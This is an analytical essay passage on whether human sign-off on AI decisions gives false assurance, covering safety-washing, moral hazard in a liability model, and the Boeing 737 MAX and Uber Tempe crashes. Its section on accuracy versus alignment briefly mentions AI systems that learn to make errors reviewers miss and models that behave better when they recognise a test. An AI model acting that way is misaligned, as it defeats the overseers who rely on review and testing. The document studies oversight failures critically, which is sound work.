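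They may have wanted to reassure people anyway. One stated purpose of the Act is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, and a safeguard that makes the public more willing to use AI serves that purpose even if it prevents few errors. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) see a similar attitude in a 2023 British government white paper, which contrasts chatbots that have "little need for human oversight" with a medical triage system that makes recommendations to a human. They infer that readers are supposed to find the human reassuring. That seems a fair reading of how the text presents oversight, but civil servants can present a safeguard favourably while privately doubting it.

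On this evidence, premise 2 is plausible but unproven. Many people want a human involved, and some trust AI more when a human clearly makes the decision. None of these studies establishes that the public or the people who set testing budgets overestimate how many errors the human catches.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

When people overrate a safeguard, someone may have encouraged them to. Safety-washing means misleading others into thinking that a product or organisation is safer than it is, or that an organisation cares more about safety than it does. The term comes from "greenwashing", in which companies misleadingly present themselves or their products as environmentally friendly.

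Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many contributors interested in AI alignment. The post begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on maintaining it and many millions on television advertisements about it. In a footnote, Scholl admits that the spending claim comes from a book hostile to Chevron and might be misleading, but says that the preserve and the advertisements certainly exist.

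Scholl worried that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have an incentive to exaggerate how much their projects helped with it. The post's example is a company that wanted to train AI to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but hadn't spoken to anyone at the company and knew its plans only from its website, so the example is weak evidence of safety-washing.

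The word may be older than the post. One commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics, though Scholl replied that a search before publication had found little. A second forum post, in January 2023, extended the idea from exaggerated claims about alignment work to any misleading impression that a product is safe or that safety is a company priority. This broader sense is more useful for discussing human sign-off, because a firm can advertise its reviewers without mentioning alignment.

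In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as improvements in safety. They examined how easily this could happen with the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers cite as evidence of safety. They combined chat models' results on a dozen tests of ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model, then checked whether the models with high scores also did well on safety benchmarks.

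Scores on safety tests often rose with capability. MT-Bench rates conversations by what people are likely to prefer, and researchers have used it to measure alignment. Its scores had a 78.7% correlation with capability, while the tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore improve its "alignment" result just by training a larger model. This doesn't prove that the larger model is no safer, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. But the larger model would have scored higher even if nobody had worked on safety, so its score is poor evidence that anyone did.

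A doctor's approval on every treatment plan is weak evidence that the plans are safe, because it would be there whether or not the doctors caught any errors.

### Humanwashing and the phrase "human in the loop"

Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of a human role "humanwashing". They apply the term to commercial promoters, and to writers and commentators who use "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible. They say the claim that a human in the loop automatically guarantees oversight and better performance is now so common online that it dominates AI-generated search summaries of the subject.

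They object partly to the metaphor of a human "in the loop", which suits a remotely operated robot. The robot's sensors report to a controller, the controller instructs the motors, the sensors report the result, and a human operator on that circuit can change what the robot does. A system that scores benefit claims has no such circuit, because its decision doesn't normally go back to where the information came from. In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, usually without expecting anything in return. Saying that an official is in the system's loop therefore leaves open whether she controls the decision or merely hears about it, and listeners can easily assume that she controls it.

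Wilson and colleagues suggest asking a few questions whenever the phrase comes up. Does it refer to training, where people's feedback does improve a model over repeated rounds, or to decisions the finished system makes? If it refers to decisions, what effect does the human have, or supposedly have, and is there evidence for it? They conclude that if the human has no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

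This is a very good rule of thumb because it requires anyone who cites a human reviewer to show that the reviewer does something. I would apply it to claims about reviewers, not to the reviewers themselves. A clinic that has just hired a careful pharmacist to check an AI's prescriptions has no evidence yet of how many errors she catches, and it misleads nobody if it says so.

The test can also let a misleading claim through. Suppose a company can prove that its reviewers stop 20% of harmful decisions, but advertises them as "complete protection". The claim passes because the reviewers have an effect and the company has evidence for it, yet customers who believe the claim will be badly wrong. The test therefore needs another question, which is whether the evidence supports an effect as large as the one claimed.

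### Deception, carelessness and sincere error

Whether a firm is lying is a separate matter from whether its customers are wrong. Imagine that BetterTogether advertises with the sentence "A doctor checks every treatment plan", and that its doctors in fact stop only 20% of DocBot's errors. Here are three ways this could have happened:

- The directors have read an audit with the 20% figure. They choose the sentence because they expect patients to assume something much better. Every word is true, and it is still deception.
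- The marketing department copied the sentence from the brochure of DocBot's vendor. Nobody at the hospital knows the catch rate because nobody thought to ask.
- Two years ago the hospital planted errors among the plans, and its doctors found 70% of them. DocBot has since improved, and the errors it still makes are harder to spot. The directors sincerely believe the old result.

In each case, patients read the same sentence and form the same false belief. The first two cases are safety-washing, because the hospital either knowingly misleads patients or invites their trust without checking that it deserves it. The third is harder to judge. In the original post, Scholl counts hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed as greenwashing, while accepting that some of the people who put them up really care, so sincerity may not rule out safety-washing. But accusing BetterTogether's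 directors of safety-washing implies that they were at fault, and they did test their doctors. It would be fairer to criticise them for not repeating the test when the software changed.

Suppose instead that the hospital advertises nothing, but patients see a doctor's name at the bottom of each plan and assume the doctor checked it. They have just as much false assurance, but the hospital has made no misleading claim, so it is not safety-washing unless it put the name there to create that impression.

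In real cases, we seldom have this much information about what people knew. OpenAI promised too much when it said that users of ChatGPT's agent mode are "always in control", because this holds only if the system recognises which actions need permission and the user recognises which are harmful. But OpenAI admitted to new risks at the same time, which fits overenthusiastic marketing or honest belief better than a plan to deceive. If the reporting is accurate, Cigna's defence of its doctors is harder to excuse, because the company tracked how fast they worked, although the people who wrote the defence may not have looked at those figures.

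Defenders of the industry can reasonably object that most firms believe in their reviewers, since a firm that thought them useless could often find a cheaper way to look responsible. I suspect this is true of many firms, and it is a good reason to be slow to accuse them of safety-washing. But a firm can give false assurance without meaning to deceive anyone, and its sincerity may even make matters worse for the people its system affects. A firm that deceives its customers about a 20% catch rate knows it has a problem and may quietly test its software for fear of a lawsuit, while a firm that sincerely believes the rate is 80% has less reason to look for problems.

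## Moral hazard: how a human backstop can lower spending on safer AI

A developer that trusts reviewers to stop its software's failures has less incentive to prevent them itself. Economists would call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear a loss or seems likely to prevent it. A householder with generous fire insurance may put off replacing old wiring. Likewise, a developer may put off testing if it counts on a human backstop, a person who should stop a failure before it does harm. Moral hazard could therefore be the causal link that premise 3 needs between people's belief in sign-off and a lower supply of verification.

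### From fire insurance to AI

*On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it for a mixture of bad character and temptation. They refused to insure people they thought dishonest, and they tried to write contracts that wouldn't tempt honest people to do wrong. The worry is older than the term. British life and fire insurers were already looking for ways to assess moral hazard in the eighteenth century, when they could no longer know every customer's reputation (Pearson, 2011, *Moral Hazard and the Assessment of Insurance Risk in Eighteenth- and Early-Nineteenth-Century Britain*).

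Kenneth Arrow brought the idea of moral hazard into economics in the 1960s, and economists stopped treating it as a matter of character. They argue that even an honest person takes less care once insured, because she has less to gain from avoiding the loss. They also apply the idea beyond insurance, to employment, bankruptcy and any other relationship that involves risk. This version is the useful one for AI because it doesn't require developers to act in bad faith.

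A human reviewer can protect a developer much as an insurer would. She may stop a failure before it costs the developer anything. She may also take the blame for a failure she missed, which protects the developer even if she never stops one.

Baker warns that economists exaggerate how much real insurance changes behaviour. Their models assume that money fully makes up for the loss, that the insured person controls whether the loss happens, and that insurers do nothing to counteract carelessness. An injured factory worker fits these assumptions badly, because no payment restores a lost hand and the employer chose the machine. A software developer fits them better, because its losses are largely financial and it decides how much to spend on testing. It also faces fewer checks on carelessness. A fire insurer can inspect a building or charge more for a dangerous one, but a doctor who signs off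 on an AI's treatment plans can rarely inspect the developer's tests or charge it for a careless release.

But Baker also reports evidence that insurance affects what people do after a loss more than what they do to prevent one. People with health insurance, for example, may see a doctor more often without getting ill more often. So a human backstop may not reduce developers' safety spending much, even if in theory it gives them a reason to spend less.

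### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology by absorbing the blame for an accident. Elish calls the operator a moral crumple zone if they had only limited control over what the system did. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver rather than the machine.

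One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators used instead was wrong. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. The trouble had begun with a clogged pipe that had been causing problems for weeks, but the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

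Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that people focused on them and overlooked the designers, managers and regulators who had left them without the information they needed. Elish describes the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian.

The nearest human doesn't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. Technicians had typed the commands, but lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault when the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose. A doctor who signs an AI's treatment plan would probably be easier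 to blame than those technicians, because her signature suggests she had the chance to object.

Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability, and does not measure what companies spend on safety. Blaming the operator creates moral hazard only if the company foresees the blame and expects it to save money. Three Mile Island is mixed evidence that this happens. The presidential commission that investigated the accident stressed human failures, but it also criticized the design, and one of its central recommendations was to design control rooms around what operators can realistically do.

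Still, Elish suggests two ways in which blame might affect who pays for an accident. Public perceptions can influence official reports and courts, and people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. For example, a doctor who accepts that she should have caught the AI's mistake is unlikely to demand compensation from its developer.

### A model of who pays for the AI's mistakes

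To find out how liability affects spending, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a mathematical model with two main characters, an AI developer and an expert who uses its product. The expert might be a doctor deciding between surgery, which is risky, and an established drug, which is safe. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides in private how much to spend on the AI's accuracy, *ρ*, and sets a price. The doctor knows how accurate the basic technology is, but cannot see whether the developer has improved it.
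2. The doctor buys the AI and asks it about a patient. With probability *q*, surgery would harm this patient, at a cost of *H*.
3. With probability *ρ*, the AI is reliable and its advice is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is no better than a coin toss.
4. If the AI recommends surgery, the doctor can check the advice, which costs her time and effort. A check exposes a hallucination with probability *m* and never raises a false alarm about reliable advice.
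5. The doctor chooses a treatment. If it harms the patient, the law decides who pays.

An unchecked AI harms the patient when surgery is dangerous, the AI hallucinates and the coin toss favours surgery. The probability of all three is *q*(1 − *ρ*)/2. A doctor who checks stops a share *m* of these failures, called her catch rate, which reduces the probability of harm to (1 − *m*)*q*(1 − *ρ*)/2.

Suppose the developer must pay for the harm. Without review, its expected bill is *q*(1 − *ρ*)*H*/2, which falls at a rate of *qH*/2 as accuracy rises. The developer therefore improves the AI until the marginal cost of accuracy reaches *qH*/2. With review, it stops when the marginal cost reaches (1 − *m*)*qH*/2. If doctors catch 60% of the dangerous mistakes, better software saves the developer only 40% as much as it would without review, because doctors would have caught the other 60% of the mistakes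 it prevents.

Now suppose that only the doctor pays for harm. The developer then spends nothing on accuracy. The doctor can't see an improvement, so she won't pay extra for it, and the developer has no other reason to make one. The doctor foresees this and pays only for the basic version. But if everyone can observe the AI's accuracy, De Chiara and colleagues find that the developer invests the efficient amount even though the doctor pays for all the harm, because a better product sells for a higher price.

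Some reduction in accuracy is sensible, because spending heavily to remove mistakes from the software would be wasteful if doctors can catch most of them cheaply. But under the model's Proposition 3, better human supervision can also lower accuracy to the point where the developer and the doctor would together have been better off with more accurate software.

This can happen when the developer can realistically either make the AI so accurate that doctors trust it without checking or make a cheaper version that they will check. As doctors get better at checking, they become willing to check systems they would otherwise have trusted, and they stop more of the failures the developer would have had to pay for, which makes the cheaper version more attractive to the developer. The developer ignores the doctor's loss from less accurate software because its choice is hidden from her and cannot change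 the price she has already agreed to.

The outcome in Proposition 3 can occur under certain conditions, but no one has estimated how often they hold. Checking must be effective enough to be worth doing, and the doctor must have a lot to lose from harming a patient, either in reputation or because she cares about the patient. Otherwise, once the developer is liable, she operates whenever the AI recommends it, without checking. Moral hazard can therefore affect the reviewer too, because making the developer pay removes one of her reasons to be careful.

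Even a rule that rewards checking can produce nominal review. De Chiara and colleagues consider a law under which a doctor escapes liability if she has checked the AI's advice. If she cares little about her reputation and no court can establish what her check revealed, she may check the advice, find that it is a hallucination and operate anyway. The check is real, but she does it only to make the developer liable, and it has no effect on her decision.

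They find a related problem with lower-risk treatments when a court can establish what the check revealed. The doctor remains liable if she finds a hallucination and goes ahead, so a check protects her only when it finds nothing. The worse she is at detecting hallucinations, the more often that happens, and the more tempting it is for her to check just to avoid liability.

### What false assurance adds

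Everyone in the model holds correct beliefs. The doctor cannot see the AI's accuracy but predicts it correctly, and the developer knows how often doctors catch mistakes. The model therefore doesn't include false assurance, and anyone applying it to nominal sign-off has to add that as an assumption.

The following illustration uses a simplified cost function and figures that do not come from the paper. Surgery would harm 20% of patients (*q* = 0.2), and each case of harm costs 100 (*H* = 100). The AI starts with an accuracy of 0.70, and raising its accuracy by *x* costs the developer 25*x*². De Chiara and colleagues assume, more realistically, that improvements get harder as the starting accuracy rises and that perfection is unaffordable. The example also assumes that doctors use the AI.

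Without review, the developer expects to pay for all the harm. The marginal saving from greater accuracy is *qH*/2 = 10, and the marginal cost is 50*x*. The two are equal when *x* = 0.20, so accuracy rises to 0.90. The chance of harm is then 0.2 × 0.10/2, or 1%.

If doctors review the AI's decisions and the developer believes they will catch 60% of the dangerous mistakes, it expects to bear only 40% of the loss. Extra accuracy then saves it money at a rate of 4 instead of 10, so it stops at *x* = 0.08, which leaves accuracy at 0.78. Without review, this AI would harm 2.2% of patients. If the doctors do catch 60% of its dangerous mistakes, the chance of harm is 0.88%, slightly lower than in the earlier case without doctors. If they catch only 10%, it is 1.98%, almost double the chance in that earlier case.

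| Catch rate the developer assumes | True catch rate | Accuracy | Developer's spending on accuracy | Chance of harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | – | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.88% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.16 | 1.98% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.08% |

If the developer assumes that doctors catch 60% of the AI's errors, they must actually catch about 55% for patients to be as safe as they would be without review. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught less than that, while participants in the heart-sound experiment caught slightly more. But those experiments did not involve this kind of developer, and a different cost function would give a different break-even point.

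The last row of the table shows ordinary moral hazard without false assurance. If the developer knows that doctors catch only 10% of dangerous mistakes, it cuts accuracy slightly, to 0.88, and the chance of harm rises from 1% to 1.08%. Most of the damage in the 60%-and-10% case therefore comes from the mistaken belief. But even when the developer knows the true rate, any review in this example that catches less than half of the dangerous mistakes leaves patients slightly worse off than no review. The chance of harm peaks at about 1.13%, when doctors catch 25%.

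An economist would also count the money the developer saves. Without review, the developer spends 1.00 on accuracy and patients suffer expected harm of 1.00, for a total cost of 2.00. Suppose the developer assumes doctors catch 60% of errors, but they actually catch 30%. The developer spends 0.16 and expected harm is 1.54, for a total of 1.70. More patients come to harm, yet the total cost is lower, provided the doctors' checks cost less than 0.30 per patient. If checking were free, review would break even on total cost at a true catch rate of about 16%. Whether the lower total is an improvement depends largely on whether injured patients receive full compensation, and on whether money can compensate them at all. Premise 4 concerns safety, so the relevant break-even rate is the higher one, 55%.

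Over 10,000 operations, the developer expects to pay for 88 cases of harm but is billed for 198. A competent developer would notice the difference and improve its software, so the mistake might not last. False assurance is more likely to persist where failures are rare, where nobody can trace them to the AI, or where the reviewer takes the blame.

The moral crumple zone matters most in the last of these cases. If patients and courts blame only the doctor who signed, the developer never receives the bills that would lead it to correct its mistake. If the developer also keeps the AI's accuracy secret, it has no reason to raise that accuracy above the original 0.70. If doctors catch 10% of the dangerous mistakes, patients would then be harmed in 2.7% of operations.

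### Accuracy is not alignment

The model concerns accuracy, and its formulas do not fully apply to alignment. In the model, a doctor is equally likely to detect any hallucination, but a system that has learned from its reviewers' approval may make the mistakes they are least likely to catch.

The developer in the model can also buy any level of accuracy short of perfection at a known price. Nobody can buy alignment this way, and extra spending on verification may reveal little. Moral hazard could still reduce that spending, because a developer that expects an approver to stop a misaligned action has less to gain from discovering the misalignment before release. But there is no basis for estimating how much less it would spend, or how much safety would be lost as a result.

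De Chiara and colleagues also assume that whoever is liable can pay in full, and they acknowledge that their conclusions about liability would change otherwise. Some failures of advanced AI could cost more than any developer owns. Removing the human reviewer would still leave a developer with too little financial reason to prevent such a failure.

### Would buyers pay for safer models?

Many developers sell to businesses that suffer when the AI fails. A hospital whose software keeps making mistakes may drive away patients and lose lawsuits, so it has good reason to pay more for a safer product. If enough buyers are willing to pay more, a developer will invest in safety to charge the higher price, however many errors it expects human reviewers to catch.

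*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) supports part of this objection. It models a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can then pay for further safety training of their own. The provider loses nothing directly when a chatbot misbehaves, but it still has a reason to invest because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble.

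The provider may still invest too little in safety, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit its safety work creates for the agencies. Together, the agencies might be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone, so they don't. But competition generally leads the agencies themselves to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

The agencies also cut their own safety training when the provider does more, which looks like moral hazard. But in Tsoy's model, combined safety investment never falls as a result, so one party's care can partly replace another's without making anyone less safe. However, the model has no human reviewers, and the agencies know how much safety they are getting from the provider.

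The two models give different results for liability because the agencies in Tsoy's model know the provider's level of safety when they negotiate, whereas the doctor in the other model has to guess. In Tsoy's model, dividing the existing liability differently between provider and agencies changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on to its customers. In the model with the doctor, liability can determine whether the developer invests at all. The objection therefore depends on whether buyers can observe safety.

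Buyers can often detect frequent and obvious mistakes. A travel agency can read its customers' complaints, and a hospital can test software on old cases whose outcomes it knows. Hidden misalignment is much harder to detect, because a buyer cannot easily learn whether a model will behave well in situations that have not yet arisen. De Chiara and colleagues note that developers often keep their training data and system designs secret. Ren and colleagues found that published scores on safety tests can mostly reflect general ability, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Tsoy's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks.

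A developer can partly make up for buyers' ignorance by promising to pay for failures. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage customers to use the product and commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement. Other developers have instead warned users that their models make mistakes and urged them to verify the output. Such a warning is honest, but it gives the user the job of catching errors and may reduce the developer's legal responsibility for any that the user misses.

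Buyers also need to bear the cost of failures to have an incentive to pay for safer AI. An insurer saves money whenever its software wrongly denies a claim and the patient doesn't appeal, so it has little reason to pay for software that makes fewer wrongful denials.

Even a buyer who is liable for all harm and knows exactly how accurate the AI is may refuse to pay for a safer version if she overestimates how many of its errors her reviewers catch. Suppose, using the figures from the example, that such a buyer is a hospital choosing between software with an accuracy of 0.78 and a version with an accuracy of 0.90. The better version costs the developer an extra 0.84 per patient and, without review, would prevent harm worth 1.20 per patient. If the hospital believes its doctors would catch 60% of the failures, it values the improvement at 0.48 and won't cover the extra cost. If it knew that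 they catch only 10%, it would value the improvement at 1.08 and buy the safer software.

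## Aircraft and cars in which a human backstop stood in for a safeguard

Economic models can explain why a developer might spend less on safety when it expects a person to stop failures, but they are not evidence that any company has done so. Companies rarely publish their discussions about leaving out a safeguard, but after a fatal crash, investigators can obtain internal documents and interview the people involved. The investigators' reports on the Boeing 737 MAX and on an Uber test car are some of the best evidence on premise 3, the claim that belief in a human backstop reduces verification.

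The pilots and the test driver in these cases had a real task and working controls, unlike the Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in batches. We can therefore learn little from these cases about purely nominal sign-off. They show what can happen when engineers and regulators count on a person to prevent failures without properly testing whether the person will. Because the cases come from crashes, they cannot show how often relying on a person works well.

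### How an assumption about pilots led to a single sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. When the reading passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

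A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Boeing had considered unintended activation and rated it a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". These ratings determine how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, examined the rating in 2019. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, together reveal four steps:

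1. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. If it continued, they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting off the stabilizer's electric motor.
2. Because it assumed a timely response, Boeing rated the hazard as "major".
3. That rating did not require redundant features such as a second sensor.
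4. Boeing let MCAS rely on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly if, among other conditions, the design minimised crew errors. But in 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found no available method for estimating how likely such errors were with a particular design.

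Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it made the test too easy. It moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In flight, the same fault would also shake the captain's control column, normally a stall warning, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it had focused on how pilots responded to MCAS, whatever the cause. It therefore did not learn how they would respond with several other alarms going off at once.

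Boeing expected pilots to react in about four seconds. According to the House committee, one of the company's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in one simulator scenario and found the result "catastrophic".

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots evaluated the change in a simulator, and Boeing kept the "major" rating.

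### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew how to switch off the stabilizer's motor. The plane landed safely in Jakarta.

The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but only partly corrected the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

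The Ethiopian crew did some of what Boeing had expected, but too slowly. MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to counter it about three seconds after it stopped, and corrected it only partly. Judging by the flight data, the crew cut off the motor after a second activation. But the nose still tended to drop, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to fly level. About half a minute before impact, the motor was apparently on again, and MCAS activated once more. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that in both accidents "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

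The crew that landed safely in Jakarta caught the failure, but this did not protect the next crew. The captain recorded several alerts in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting off the motor. The House committee concludes that the omitted information could have helped the next pilots identify the problem. A human backstop can therefore reveal a system's faults or hide them, depending on what people record.

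### Did the assumption cause Boeing to leave out the second sensor?

The documents show an unusually direct link between the assumption about pilots and the single sensor. If Boeing had assumed that some pilots would need more than ten seconds, it would have had trouble defending the "major" rating, and a more serious rating could have required a second sensor. Because of the rating, Boeing also had to verify only that the systems supporting MCAS met the standards for a "major" hazard. The FAA demanded less because it assumed pilots would stop the failure, which is good evidence for the part of premise 3 that concerns regulators.

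The assumption does not explain why Boeing did no more than the rules required. Boeing already knew how to build a more forgiving version of MCAS, because it had used one on the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. That version had at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

Cost and schedule may explain why Boeing didn't use a second sensor. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure first among the committee's five main factors. Competition with Airbus's new A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production timeline. The other factors include a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. Commercial pressure was probably Boeing's motive, but it would not have been enough if the rules had required a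 second sensor, and the assumption about pilots made the cheaper design permissible.

Poor communication may also have contributed. Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited circumstances, so the FAA paid it little attention. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators about the 2016 expansion, but an international review found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to describe the change. With fuller information, the FAA might have questioned the rating despite its confidence in pilots.

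### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had one operator, an Uber employee who sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

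The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed emergency braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do, without alerting the operator. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

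Uber had weakened or removed three safeguards:

- **Volvo's emergency braking.** The car, a Volvo, came with a system that could brake for pedestrians, but Uber's software switched it off when the car drove itself. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
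- **Uber's own emergency braking.** The one-second delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber introduced it because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.
- **The second operator.** Until autumn 2017, another employee sat in the passenger seat and took notes on unusual events. Uber gave that task to the person behind the wheel after installing a tablet that simplified it. This allowed the company to run more test cars. GM's Cruise used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

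In a preliminary finding quoted by Fortune (2018), the NTSB wrote that "the vehicle operator is relied on to intervene and take action." In its final report, the NTSB also called the operator the primary countermeasure in an emergency. Her presence helps explain why Uber considered the delay acceptable, but the reasons for weakening the two braking systems were technical and would have existed without her.

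Those technical problems were also solvable. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands would take priority, and removed the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. Without an operator to rely on, Uber would have had a stronger reason to make these changes before the crash. This is an inference from the design, and it is weaker evidence for premise 3 than the documented link between Boeing's assumption and its hazard rating.

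General carelessness and a wish to test more cars explain Uber's weak software and weak supervision at least as well as excessive trust in the operator does. If Uber had weakened its software because it had great faith in human supervision, it would probably have protected that supervision. Instead, it cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed the video that showed whether the remaining operator was paying attention. Its self-driving unit also had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

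### The operator and the blame

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

Uber already had evidence that its operators could become distracted. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. It usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible violation, so it may well have missed others. The NTSB adds that people are very bad at monitoring automation, especially when failures are rare. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

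The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish calls this crash an example of a moral crumple zone, but the operator had more control than that term usually implies, since she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. She was at fault, and Uber had designed a system that depended on her staying alert through a monotonous task. Because only she was prosecuted, Uber did not have to answer for that design in criminal court.

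### When a supervising driver changes the rules

Car regulation is a more direct test of whether a human role reduces scrutiny. Engineers and regulators commonly divide driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a car can steer and adjust its speed, but the driver must constantly supervise it. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when prompted. The boundary between driver assistance and automated driving therefore depends partly on what the human must do.

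A human backstop may give companies a way around stricter rules. In December 2016, Uber began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a California testing permit, arguing it did not need one because a person had to monitor them. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona.

Arizona relied more on the person in the car. An executive order of 1 March 2018, 17 days before Herzberg's death, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, and that they could reach a low-risk state, for example by stopping, if the driving system failed. Companies that kept a person inside did not have to provide this confirmation, and Uber did not provide it.

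Arizona's order comes close to the clearest kind of evidence for premise 3, a rule that waives a safety requirement because a human is present. But Arizona waived very little, since it did not require the companies to submit test results and had no process for checking whether their statements were true. The order shows that a human role can lower what a regulator asks for, but not that Arizona lost much verification as a result.

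Federal regulators also required little of unsupervised systems in 2019. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards, had no performance standard for automated driving. It invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not publish evaluations of them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise. The order covered some minor crashes only if they involved automated driving. NHTSA relaxed the requirements for both kinds of system in 2025. Under such a rule, regulators learn less about a system's smaller failures if its manufacturer says a driver must supervise it, even though a small failure that leaves the driver unhurt can be useful evidence about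 the software.

### The case for supervised systems

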